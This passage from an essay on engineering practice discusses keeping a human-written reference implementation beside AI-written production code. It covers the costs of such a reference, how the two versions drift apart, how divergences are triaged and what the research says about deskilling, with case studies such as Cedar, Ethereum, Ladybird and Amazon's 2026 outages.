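The few real alarms may still justify the investigations if they reveal expensive errors. Suppose each investigation costs 400 euros of engineers' time. At the original rates, the bank spends about 1,300 euros for each production error it finds, and after the AI improves, at least 80,000 euros. That is far too much to spend on catching a wrongly declined 50-euro payment, but it is cheap if the error would have let a thief empty thousands of accounts. There seems to be no evidence that the faults left in very reliable AI code are usually expensive, so the bank has to justify the expense separately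 for each function. It can also investigate alarms in order of the damage a production error would do, starting with large payments that the production version approved and the reference declined.

The calculation also counts payments, and a single fault can affect hundreds of them. Once the engineers correct how the reference handles midnight, all the alarms from that fault stop. A reference that seldom changes should therefore raise fewer false alarms as it ages, while each AI rewrite of the production version can introduce new faults. The 99.5% figure applies only if the human failure rate stays at 0.2%, which would mean that the bank had fixed few of the faults behind its alarms or kept adding new ones.

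In practice, even very short references contain faults. The ShardStore models had 450 lines and the implementation about 44,000, yet the models accounted for two of the 16 issues that Bornholt and colleagues list. That is about 14 times as many issues per line as in the implementation, although two issues are too few to generalise from.

### Two defensible readings

In their 2026 repetition of the Knight-Leveson experiment, Ron and colleagues found a disagreement in which neither version is clearly wrong. Two conditions in the anti-missile specification test whether three points form an angle far enough from a straight line. In radians, the angle must be less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where π is a straight line and ε is a given margin.

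A programmer can measure the interior angle θ, which is never more than π, and check whether it is less than π − ε. Another can measure the angle around the outside, 2π − θ, and check whether it is greater than π + ε. In exact arithmetic the two methods always agree, because

2π − θ > π + ε whenever θ < π − ε, and only then.

The programs must compare numbers using a supplied function, REALCOMPARE, which treats two numbers as equal if they are within a relative tolerance of each other. The allowed difference grows with the size of the numbers, so it is larger around π + ε than around π − ε.

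For example, let ε be 1 and the tolerance be one millionth of the threshold. The threshold is about 2.14 for the interior angle and 4.14 for the outside angle, so the tolerances are about 2.14 and 4.14 millionths. If the interior angle is 3 millionths below its threshold, the first method treats it as smaller, so the condition holds. The second method treats the outside angle as equal to its threshold, so the condition does not hold.

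Ron and colleagues' reference uses the interior angle, but some of the programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro use the outside angle. Ron and colleagues call the specification ambiguous, yet they count any difference from the reference as a failure, so they record these programs as wrong. If their reference had used the outside angle, that choice would have counted as correct.

An organisation in this position should change the specification before it changes either program. The specification's owner can choose one method, or state that both answers are acceptable very close to the threshold. If engineers only edit the AI's code to match the reference, the specification stays ambiguous and the next rewrite may bring the disagreement back.

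Sometimes it is better to remove the feature the two versions disagree about. An early, unreleased version of Cedar could report the size of a piece of text, and the model and the production code measured it differently. A program can count bytes, code points (the numbered units of the Unicode standard) or graphemes (what a reader sees as single characters). A flag emoji is one grapheme, two code points and, in the common UTF-8 encoding, eight bytes. The Cedar team dropped the feature because they decided it would confuse users more than it helped them.

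### Correct versions that disagree near a threshold

Two versions can also disagree when the specification is clear and neither contains a fault. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that this is unavoidable when programs make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision. Two correct programs can compute slightly different results that fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and then produce completely different outputs.

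Suppose a customer of the bank has a 500-euro limit and makes several payments in dollars. One version converts each payment to euros and then adds them up, while the other adds the dollars and converts the total. One gets 499.9999999999 euros and authorises the last payment, but the other gets 500.0000000001 and declines it.

A tolerance only moves the problem. If both versions accept any total up to 500.0001, their results can still fall on either side of 500.0001. Rounding fails for a similar reason. If a rule always rounded neighbouring values to the same result, 1 and 2 would round to the same number, as would 2 and 3, and so on until every value had the same result and the comparison was meaningless. Brilliant and colleagues proved that no useful rule can prevent these disagreements if each version applies it without communicating with the other.

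The textbook chapter calls exact arithmetic impractical, which is reasonable for programs that process sensor readings. Banks have an easier problem because they can count in whole cents. The specification could require both versions to convert each payment to whole cents, using a stated rounding rule, before adding it to the total. Correct versions would then always get the same total.

Where exact arithmetic isn't possible, Brilliant and colleagues suggest that each version should signal when a value was too close to a threshold to trust. A voting system ignores versions that send this signal. With only two versions, a signal from either one leaves nothing to compare, so the system loses its check for that input.

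How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the programs remember:

- If they remember nothing, it usually ends as soon as the inputs move away from the threshold.
- If they regularly update what they remember, it ends at the next update. An aircraft's computers may briefly disagree about which flight mode applies at a certain height, then agree again as the aircraft climbs.
- If they never reconsider a decision, it may last indefinitely. One version may decide that a sensor has failed and ignore it from then on, while the other continues to use it. The only practical remedy the chapter offers is to switch to a backup or a fail-safe system.

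The bank would have the third problem if a declined payment also blocked the customer's card. An initial difference of a fraction of a cent could then lead one version to decline everything the customer later tried to buy.

An engineer should not dismiss a divergence as rounding just because it occurs near a threshold, because the missing equals sign also changes the result only at exactly 500 euros. The engineer can distinguish the two causes by comparing the totals inside the two programs. If both totals are exactly 500 and the programs make different decisions, one of them has the wrong inequality. If the totals differ in their last digits, rounding is the more likely cause.

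### What a live system can do

Triage can take days, but a live system may need an answer in less than a second. If it waits for both versions before acting, it can stop safely, use the reference's output, use the more cautious output, or refer the decision to a person. It can't take a majority vote with only two versions, and a third version written by AI would not be a neutral tie-breaker, because AI-written programs share so many mistakes that it would tend to agree with the production version.

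The table shows what would happen to a million payments under each of these choices, at the original failure rates. It assumes that half of each version's errors, and half of the shared ones, are wrong approvals, and that the person asked always decides correctly.

| Response to a disagreement | Wrong approvals | Wrong declines | Payments held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the production version's output | 500 | 500 | 0 |
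| Use the reference's output | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Decline if either version declines | 81 | 1,419 | 0 |
| Ask a person | 81 | 81 | 2,676 |

Using the reference's output whenever the two versions disagree gives the same results as running the reference alone, because the outputs are identical everywhere else. This makes sense only if the reference is more reliable, or if the production version has crashed or just had a bad update.

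Taking the more cautious output cuts wrong approvals by 84%, but nearly triples wrong declines and raises the total number of errors by half. That may be worthwhile for large transfers, where a wrong approval can cost far more than a delay, but the extra declines would annoy many people making everyday purchases such as groceries.

Asking a person gives the fewest errors, but at five minutes per case, 2,676 cases take about 223 hours. If the bank handled a million payments a day, it would need 28 people working eight-hour shifts, and customers would have to wait at the till. Almeida and colleagues assume that something picks the right output whenever the two versions differ, so the ratios they report correspond to this row of the table.

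If the system can stop safely, stopping is the simplest response. A bank can pause its overnight interest calculation until someone has investigated, and a reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down. False alarms still cost money, but the system does not have to determine which version is right.

An aircraft in flight has no such option, so something else must take over. An Airbus computer can switch itself off when its two channels disagree because another computer is ready to replace it, while the Shuttle's crew decided when to engage the backup. A designer with only two versions must choose in advance which one will keep running.

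A reference may be a poor choice to take over in production, even if it is correct and fast. In Cedar's tests, the Lean model's authorisation code ran in 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust version. The team still did not put it into production, partly because the code that Lean generates is hard to read when engineers are diagnosing a failure in a live system. A reference meant to take over also needs monitoring, an up-to-date copy of the data, and regular practice at switching, all of which make it larger and harder to maintain.

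### Who may change the reference

Only the people who maintain the reference should be able to change it, and only when triage has found a fault in it or the owner of the payment rules has changed the specification. They should work from the rule and the reduced input, without seeing the AI's code. The production team should not be able to change the reference because it may have a release waiting for the comparison to pass. The maintainers also have a conflict of interest when they have already interpreted an ambiguous rule one way, so they should not have the final say on what it means.

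Amazon instead requires ShardStore's developers to update the reference models whenever they change the code, and the build fails if they don't. Bornholt and colleagues wrote the models in the same programming language as the code to make these updates easy. The rule keeps the models current, but a developer who misunderstands a requirement may put the same mistake in both the model and the code. A bank that wants independent versions should therefore not copy this rule.

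The worst policy is to edit the reference to match the AI's version whenever the two disagree. This policy is tempting because most of the edits would be right. At the original failure rates, 69% would correct a fault in the reference, and with the improved AI at least 99.5% would. Anyone who checked a small sample of the edits would probably approve of the policy.

All the other edits copy production errors into the reference. At the original rates, the 838 errors that comparison could have caught become coincident failures, and the production version still makes all 1,000 of its errors. The two versions now agree on all those payments, but their agreement is no longer evidence that the payments are right.

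People can do similar damage by setting the comparison to ignore a difference. GitHub's Scientist library allows this for known differences, which is useful while a new version is unfinished. But GitHub also turned off a feature of Git's newer merging code to make that code match an older library. According to the commit message *merge-ort*, this "temporary" setting lasted years longer than intended and happened to keep a bug from appearing. The bank should give each exception an owner and an expiry date.

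Exceptions to the rule that the two versions must agree should be narrow. When the ShardStore tests simulate a disk failure, the implementation may return no data where the model returns some, but it may never return wrong data. The team also runs the tests without simulated failures, so that the looser rule does not hide unrelated faults.

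## What two versions cost to maintain and how they drift apart

Most of the work on a reference implementation comes after it is first written. Whenever the bank adds a payment rule, someone must also add it to the reference by hand. If the bank skips that step, the two versions start to follow different rules.

### A yearly cost formula

The yearly cost has five parts:

*C* = *W*/*T* + *n* × *c* + *R* + *d* × *v* + *K*

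*W* is the cost of writing the reference, and *T* is the number of years before somebody has to rewrite it. The bank changes its rules *n* times a year, and repeating one change in the reference costs *c*. *R* is the cost of computing time for the comparison and of maintaining the comparison code. Engineers investigate *d* divergences a year at a cost of *v* each, counting all alarms from one fault as one divergence. *K* is the cost of retaining people who are able and allowed to write the reference, including their training, practice and handovers.

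The table applies the formula to a 600-line reference implementation for payment authorisation. Every input is an assumption, including the engineer's rate of 800 euros a day.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Euros a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the reference | 20 days, spread over 5 years | 3,200 |
| Repeating changes | 12 rule changes, 2 days each | 19,200 |
| Running the comparison | 10 days of upkeep and 500 euros of computing | 8,500 |
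| Investigating divergences | 40 separate cases, half a day each | 16,000 |
| Retaining people | 3 people, 15 extra days each | 36,000 |
| Total | | 82,900 |

That is a little under half of one engineer's working year. Writing the reference makes up only 4% of it, so a bank that approves the project based on the first month's work will badly underestimate the cost. Retention is the largest item because the module is so small. Writing and changing it takes 28 days a year on average, or about nine days for each of the three people, which is hardly enough to keep anyone familiar with it. A second module of the same size would cost only another 46,900 euros if the same three people could look after both without extra training.

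*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives logged hours for a set of Amazon tools that analyse rules written in Cedar, the company's language for access rules, for example to check whether a rule denies every request. The 2,239 lines of the model took 158 hours, or about 14 lines an hour. At that speed, 600 lines would take about five days. The bank's 20 days allow for reading the payment rules, writing tests and working more slowly than a specialist.

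The two days for each change are harder to defend. Torlak also reports what it took to add three features to Cedar's own model and its proofs:

| Feature | Lines added | Person-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types with a fixed list of members | 107 | 3 |
| Dates and durations | 950 | 26 |
| Tags | 367 | 1 |

The number of lines doesn't predict the time well. The work on dates and durations included resolving ambiguities in the written proposal, which would have been necessary even without a second version. All three figures also include proofs, which an ordinary reference doesn't need. Still, if each of the bank's changes took ten days, the average for these three, its total would rise to 159,700 euros.

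Computing is cheap by comparison. According to *How We Built Cedar*, Amazon gives each of its tests four virtual processors for six hours a day. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, each test costs about 440 euros a year.

### Why cheap AI code does not make the reference cheap

N-version programming fell out of favour partly because of its cost. Hickey (2026) argues in *Jas* that AI has removed that objection. Working alone in the evenings for seven weeks, Hickey directed an AI system to build five versions of a drawing program, each for a different platform. The versions contain about 300,000 lines of code and share a 23,000-line specification. Hickey estimates the work took 120 to 160 hours, and thinks a competent developer without AI would need one to two years for a single version. These estimates are rough, since Hickey inferred the hours from the times of code changes and had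 no comparison group.

The extra versions did expose gaps in the specification. When a user dragged a green colour's saturation down to zero and back up, two versions returned red because they had reset the hue when the colour became grey. The other two desktop versions kept the green hue. The specification had not covered this, so Hickey added a rule. By Hickey's account, a second version exposes most such gaps and a third exposes a few more, while the cost rises in proportion to the number of versions.

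This argument applies to versions that AI writes. In the formula, *W*, *c* and *K* cover work that AI did in Hickey's project. A human-only rule requires people to do that work by hand, which eliminates the saving. AI can still lower *R* a little by maintaining the tools that run the tests. Even in Hickey's project, testing by hand took the largest share of the remaining time.

When AI reduces the work on production code, the reference looks more expensive by comparison. Suppose the bank's 12 yearly changes once took 24 days in each version. If AI cuts the production work to 3 days, the total falls from 48 days to 27, but the reference's share rises from half to almost nine-tenths. A manager looking for savings will notice the reference first.

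The number of changes may rise too. If the bank starts changing its payment rules weekly because the production code has become so easy to edit, repeating the changes by hand will cost 83,200 euros a year, slightly more than the whole original budget. However, *n* counts changes to the rules, not to the code. A rewrite that only makes a function faster requires no edit to the reference. It may still introduce a fault, and an unchanged reference is most useful in that case.

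Hickey acknowledges that AI-written versions share habits learned from the same training data, which makes them less independent than versions written by separate human teams. The five versions also use the same specification, and Hickey carried fixes from one to the next in a fixed order. Jas is therefore good evidence that extra versions have become easy to produce, but much weaker evidence that they would catch an error the AI tends to make in every version.

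### How drift sets in

Two versions drift apart gradually when changes reach one and not the other. Drift can begin with a sensible decision. Suppose that in March the bank stops counting public transport fares towards the 500-euro limit. The AI adds the rule to the production version the same afternoon. One of the reference's authors is on holiday and the other two are busy, so the reference still counts fares.

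The bank compares daily totals as well as decisions, and the totals now differ for every customer who has taken a bus. The log fills with unnecessary alarms whose cause everyone knows. An engineer mutes the comparison for fares, which make up 5% of payments, and intends to restore it once the reference is updated.

That does not stop the alarms, because a customer's total stays different for the rest of the day. The engineer widens the exemption to cover every later payment by anyone who has paid a fare that day. If those customers make 30% of all payments, the bank no longer checks almost a third of its payments.

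In May the bank decides how to treat refunds for cancelled trains. The people writing the reference can't add this rule until they have added the one from March, so it joins the backlog and gets its own exemption. By autumn, catching up would take weeks. The quickest way is to read the production code and copy what it does, but then the reference would no longer be independent on the rules that nobody has checked.

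A small exemption for each change is enough to do serious damage. If each of the year's 12 changes removes 5% of the payments that the bank still compares, the share left at the end of the year is

0.95¹² ≈ 54%.

The loss of coverage matters more than its size because the exempted payments are the ones that depend on the newest code. If new code has more faults than old code, as NASA found with the Shuttle, the bank is still checking only the half of its payments that is less likely to go wrong. The daily report shows no divergences, and a manager who doesn't know about the exemptions may take that as good news.

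### Keeping the versions in step

One remedy is to change the specification before changing either version. The owner of the payment rules writes down the new rule for fares, and both teams start from that text on the same day. People can then also notice the question about cancelled trains before anyone writes code.

Thousands of computers on the Ethereum blockchain have to reach the same result for every transaction, and they run several separately developed programs, known as clients. The Ethereum Foundation's *Specifications* describes a reference implementation in Python, the Execution Layer Specifications (EELS), which people can read, run and step through. Protocol changes generally go into EELS first, where the teams behind at least half a dozen clients can study them. The EELS team also uses it to generate tests for the clients and helps client developers track down failures. Ethereum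 Foundation documents say that the team feeds the findings back into the specification.

EELS contains a complete copy of the rules for each upgrade of the protocol. When the Ethereum Foundation (2023) introduced EELS, it pointed out that production clients often mix several upgrades in the same code, which makes them harder to follow. A bank whose rules changed in March could likewise keep one complete reference for the old rules and another for the new ones. This requires more lines of code, but each copy is easy to read, and an engineer can still check a disputed payment from February.

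A second remedy is to block every release until the reference is up to date and the two versions agree. The fare rule would then have waited until somebody was back from holiday. This prevents drift almost completely, but it limits the AI to the speed of the people who write the reference. The cost formula leaves out what those delays cost the bank. The bank also needs an exemption for changes that can't wait, such as a fix for a security hole that thieves are already using, and the block will remain effective only if exemptions stay rare.

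Each exemption should also expire automatically, so that the comparison fails and releases stop once the expiry date has passed. If the bank grants one exemption a month and each lasts no more than a month, about one is in force at a time. If each covers 5% of payments, the bank would still be comparing 95% of payments at the end of the year instead of 54%.

Finally, the bank can publish the number of divergences together with the share of behaviour it still compares. The best measure of that share is probably the percentage of real payments compared without an exemption, with a separate figure for payments that depend on rules from the past year. The share of code that the tests reach is less informative. In one kind of test, Cedar's random inputs reached every line of the code being tested, but many only exercised error handling. In another, 35.5% of the conditions in the generated rules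 were just "true" or "false", so they tested almost nothing. A new generator cut that share to 9.7%.

### Cedar, a pair that Amazon keeps in step

Cedar is the best-documented case of engineers maintaining a small, readable version beside production code for years. Applications send Cedar requests such as "may this user edit this document?", and it allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. The small version, a Lean model, expresses this in a few lines. The production version, written in Rust, adds optimisations, error messages and support for different file formats.

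The sizes in 2024, in lines of code, were as follows:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Production Rust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator and authoriser, which apply the rules | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator, which checks rules for errors before use | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser, which reads the text of the rules | none | none | 4,114 |
| Sets and maps written for the model | 244 | 681 | none |
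| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

For the components that have a model, the model is about a seventh the size of the production code. The Rust side also has more than 20,000 lines of tests.

According to *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, an article by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, no new version of Cedar comes out unless its model, proofs and differential tests are all up to date. The rule also covers new features, so a developer who adds one to the Rust code has to wait to release it until the model has it too. The rule was still in force in April 2026, when de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, put the number of comparisons at about 100 million a night.

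By 2024, testing had found 21 bugs. Ten were the divergences described earlier between the two versions. The other 11 came from checking the Rust code alone against general properties, such as that printing a rule and reading it back in should produce the same rule. Amazon's engineers found four more bugs in the validator while writing the model and its proofs, including one that could make the validator run forever. Random testing had missed that bug because the inputs that trigger it are so rare.

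*How We Built Cedar* also lists nine bugs that the tests missed. Three, including the endless loop, needed inputs that the generators were unlikely to produce. The other six involved things the tests did not cover, such as badly formed input and functions that no test called, so running more comparisons each night would not have found them.

Cedar differs from a human-only reference in two ways. The same group of engineers writes both versions, which makes them less independent, and Amazon has no published rule against using AI to write the model. People wrote the original two versions, and Torlak measures later additions in hours and days of developers' time, but Amazon does not appear to have said whether those developers now use AI.

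Elsewhere at Amazon, AI already helps keep a Lean model current. De Moura describes a compiler for the company's Trainium chips with about 200,000 lines of Lean. The specification of the chip's instructions changes several times a week, and de Moura calls the team's use of Claude to keep up essential. If there were three changes a week and each took two days, the work would need more than one full-time engineer, so a human-only version of this model would probably drift within a month.

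In *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, Pant (2026), another Amazon engineer, proposes a division of labour that comes closer to a human-only reference: "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof." If Amazon applied this to Cedar, people would maintain the short Lean model and AI would write the Rust. But Pant also allows AI to turn a plain-language requirement into the formal specification, with a person checking the result. A Lean model produced that way would have the same weakness as any reviewed code.

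### Choosing what to duplicate

An organisation can afford a reference for only a small part of its software, so it makes sense to start with the code whose faults would do the most harm. Suppose the bank expects one serious fault in payment authorisation every five years, and expects the comparison to catch four out of five such faults before they do much harm. The reference would then catch an average of 0.16 serious faults a year. At 82,900 euros a year, it pays for itself if each of those faults would otherwise cost more than about 520,000 euros. A fault that lets thieves empty accounts could easily cost more than that, unlike a misplaced button in the bank's app. The result depends heavily on the guess about frequency, so the bank should repeat the calculation with several values.

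Stability matters almost as much, because each rule change means more work and another chance for the reference to fall behind. Severity and stability can conflict. Fraud rules, for example, protect a lot of money but may change every week as criminals adapt. The bank could leave those rules out of the reference and duplicate only the underlying rules that seldom change, such as the one that no payment may exceed the available balance. The reference would then miss errors in the fraud rules, but it would still catch a rewrite that allowed a payment larger than the balance.

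The reference should also be small enough for one person to understand completely. Otherwise, when an author leaves, the others may be afraid to edit parts of it and will be tempted to ask an AI to explain them. Cedar's engineers left the parser out of the model, partly because Lean had no suitable tools for building one. That kept the model small, but it left nothing to compare the parser with, and two of the nine missed bugs were in the parser. Leaving out a component is reasonable if another check covers it, as the print-and-read test partly does for Cedar's parser.

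Speed is the easiest requirement to drop from the reference version. The production version of the bank's function might keep a running total for each customer and update it with every payment, because adding up the whole day's payments each time would be too slow at busy hours. The reference can add them all up again, which takes fewer lines and avoids a stored total that could go wrong. If the production version fails to subtract a refund even once, the two totals will differ. A simple reference is not enough where timing is part of the requirement, because it can show that a payment got the right answer but not that the answer arrived before the card terminal timed out.

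### Whether references survive

Ladybird's C++ code served as a reference only briefly. When Kling announced the Rust translation on 23 February 2026, the plan was already to retire the C++ code once the team was comfortable with the new version. The commit that removed the C++ parser is dated 19 March, 24 days after the announcement, according to remotebranch.eu's *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of the project's history.

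Ladybird deleted about 20,000 lines of C++ in all, including the code that turned JavaScript into bytecode, which ended the lockstep comparison. The team could then simplify parts of the Rust code that existed only for compatibility with the old version. While both versions had to produce identical bytecode, any improvement to it would have meant changing the C++ code too. The old code is still in the project's history, but it can only process JavaScript as Ladybird supported it in March 2026, so it becomes less useful as a reference with every feature the developers add.

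Ladybird's experience shows how quickly a good reference can disappear when the comparison has found no differences and the old code gets in the way of new work. Ladybird never planned to keep two versions, so this isn't evidence that a deliberate attempt would fail. But maintainers of a human-only reference would face the same pressure to remove it after a year without a serious divergence, even though that may mean only that the AI made no serious mistakes that year.

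Ethereum's clients show that even a deliberate policy of redundancy can lose support. They are complete production programs, so they cost far more than a small reference. The Ethereum Foundation (2021) planned to give at least 4 million dollars that year to the teams behind five execution clients, the programs that process transactions. By 2026, former Foundation coordinator Trent Van Epps put the cost of supporting more than ten client, research and coordination teams at about 30 million dollars a year, according to Digital Money Box's *Ethereum Core Development Funding Could Face Pressure Within Months*. Crowdfund Insider's *Former Ethereum Foundation Insider Flags Potential Funding Crisis* reports that a four-year programme that helped pay for the clients ended in April 2026 with no named successor. The Defiant reports that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin now expects clients to specialise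 instead of remaining nearly identical versions kept mainly for redundancy.

Amazon kept its Lean code after a port much like Ladybird's. Developers used Torlak's Lean tools to build a demonstration of a service for analysing Cedar rules, then ported the tools to Rust for production. Customers now use the Rust service, and the Lean version still serves as the oracle for daily random tests. Amazon probably kept the Lean code partly because it also needs it for its proofs, which are about that code and would be lost with it. EELS has other uses too, since developers try out protocol changes in it and use it to generate tests. Ladybird's C++ code had no other use once the Rust version was running. A human-only reference has a second use only if writing it keeps people in practice.

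## Whether writing the human version preserves skill

Keeping people in practice justifies a reference implementation only if they practise skills the bank will need. At least four skills matter, and work on the reference exercises some of them far more than others.

The people who write the human version practise turning rules into working code. They also learn the payment rules thoroughly, because they have to decide how every refund and midnight payment affects the total. But they may not read the production code, in which case they don't learn how it stores those totals or which other services it depends on. If it fails, they will know what it should be doing but have little idea how it works.

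Engineers who write the reference get even less practice at diagnosing failures under pressure, because no customer is waiting for the reference. They also don't practise judging AI output, because they aren't allowed to see it. The engineer who investigates divergences practises both, though usually with days to find the answer, and may learn more from the arrangement than anyone else.

### Bainbridge's argument

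The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other systems under automatic control. Designers automate work because they consider human operators unreliable, and they leave people the tasks that they could not automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the controller and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and a good mental picture of the plant, which people acquire by running it. The controller now runs the plant, so the operator no longer gets that practice. The job has also become harder, because an operator usually has to step in when something unusual is happening.

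Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it by hand, but their successors never learn them. The most dependable automation may therefore need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. Most senior programmers today learned to write code before AI could do it for them, so a bank might not notice any loss of skill until they retire.

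Her remedies were to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, to train them on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Writing a reference is like running the plant by hand, except that people work on a separate, simpler program. An operator who controls a real furnace for half an hour also learns how it is behaving that week, whereas people writing a reference learn nothing about the current behavior of the production system.

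### Programmers learning something new

Nobody appears to have followed experienced programmers for months to see whether AI makes them worse at working without it. The best experiment on programmers is about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to use Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, with or without an AI assistant. All of them had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

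The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone. This is probably the best evidence for writing a reference by hand, since whoever writes it also has to find and correct their own mistakes.

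How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 members of the AI group into six patterns:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
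| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, and the other 12 about 33%. These groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. Still, a bank that cared only about learning, not independence, could probably let its engineers ask an AI for explanations.

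Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior. However, 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience, and the AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience. The result may therefore apply to experienced engineers learning an unfamiliar system.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects to people treating Shen and Tamkin's experiment as proof that AI makes programmers "slower and dumber". The experiment can't prove that, because it tested people immediately after about an hour of learning and did not test whether they forget what they already know. It is most relevant to a newcomer on the reference team. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with coding agents, because agents leave people less to think about, but they did not test agents.

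### Pilots and doctors who already had the skill

An experienced engineer on the team instead risks losing an ability they already have. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) defines deskilling as this kind of loss, caused by doing less independent work. The evidence for it comes from aviation and medicine.

Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the automation they used. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered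 while the automation was flying often did worse at these tasks.

If programming is similar to flying, an engineer will remember how to write a loop long after losing the habit of working out what a large program is doing. Writing a small reference mostly exercises the more durable skill, so it would do little to prevent that loss. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

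The medical studies did measure change over time. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

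In the later period, these doctors still did an average of 34 examinations each without AI. If the software caused the decline, regular unassisted work was not enough to prevent it in people who used AI the rest of the time. An engineer who writes the reference for nine days a year and directs AI agents for the other 200 would be in a similar position but have far less practice. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season may explain part of the decline.

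A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
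| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations while the Norwegians had stopped. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline, though they may simply have improved with time.

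A moderate decline in detection would fit both the Polish and Norwegian results, although the two teams counted different growths. In Poland, exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegians, the corresponding interval was 0.76 to 1.12. Spotting a polyp depends on attention to a screen, and that attention may fade and return faster than an engineer's knowledge of a program.

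If skill does come back after a few weeks of unassisted work, a bank could let its engineers relearn when they need to, but that would be little help in a six-hour outage.

### The Amazon outages of March 2026

Some commentators think such an outage has already happened because people no longer understood their own software. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed several times within a week. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives figures for two of the failures. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and the failure led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers. On 5 March, the company lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without formal documentation and approval.

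Amazon and the press disagree about the part AI played. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. Fortune (2026) repeats these phrases. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the newspaper saw two versions of the document and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

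Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread so far, and says the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims.

The remedy is also disputed. NDTV reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, ordered a 90-day "reset" for about 335 critical systems, with two reviewers for each change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts can be true if the reset applied to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

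An O'Reilly article treats the outages as a case of "cognitive debt", the gap between how complex a system is and how well its team understands it. The article describes two outages of about six hours each and attributes them to AI-assisted code that nobody had properly checked. That doesn't match Amazon's account, and Roytburg reports a six-hour duration only for the 5 March outage. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the same events as a lesson in how companies govern risk.

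The public record better supports the governance explanation. The larger outage followed a change that skipped an existing approval process, and an engineer who understands a system can still skip a process. The wiki incident fits the idea of lost understanding a little better, since someone who knew the system well might have recognised that the advice was out of date. But an engineer who read the old page without AI could have made the same mistake. Roytburg also notes that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, so any lost knowledge may have left with those employees. To settle the matter, Amazon would have to publish how long its engineers took to find each cause and whether anyone on duty had worked on the code.

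Writing a reference would probably not have prevented the wiki mistake. People learn which internal instructions are out of date by operating a system, and those who write a reference do not operate the production version.

### How much practice a small module gives

The bank's 600-line reference needs about 28 days of writing and editing a year, shared by three people. Most of that time goes to two-day edits to code they already know. If a newcomer replaces one of them each year, each person stays for three years, and 12 people will have worked on the reference after ten years. But this rotation divides the same work among more people, so each gets only about 28 days of practice in total. If the bank rewrites the reference every five years, two in five will leave without having written it from scratch.

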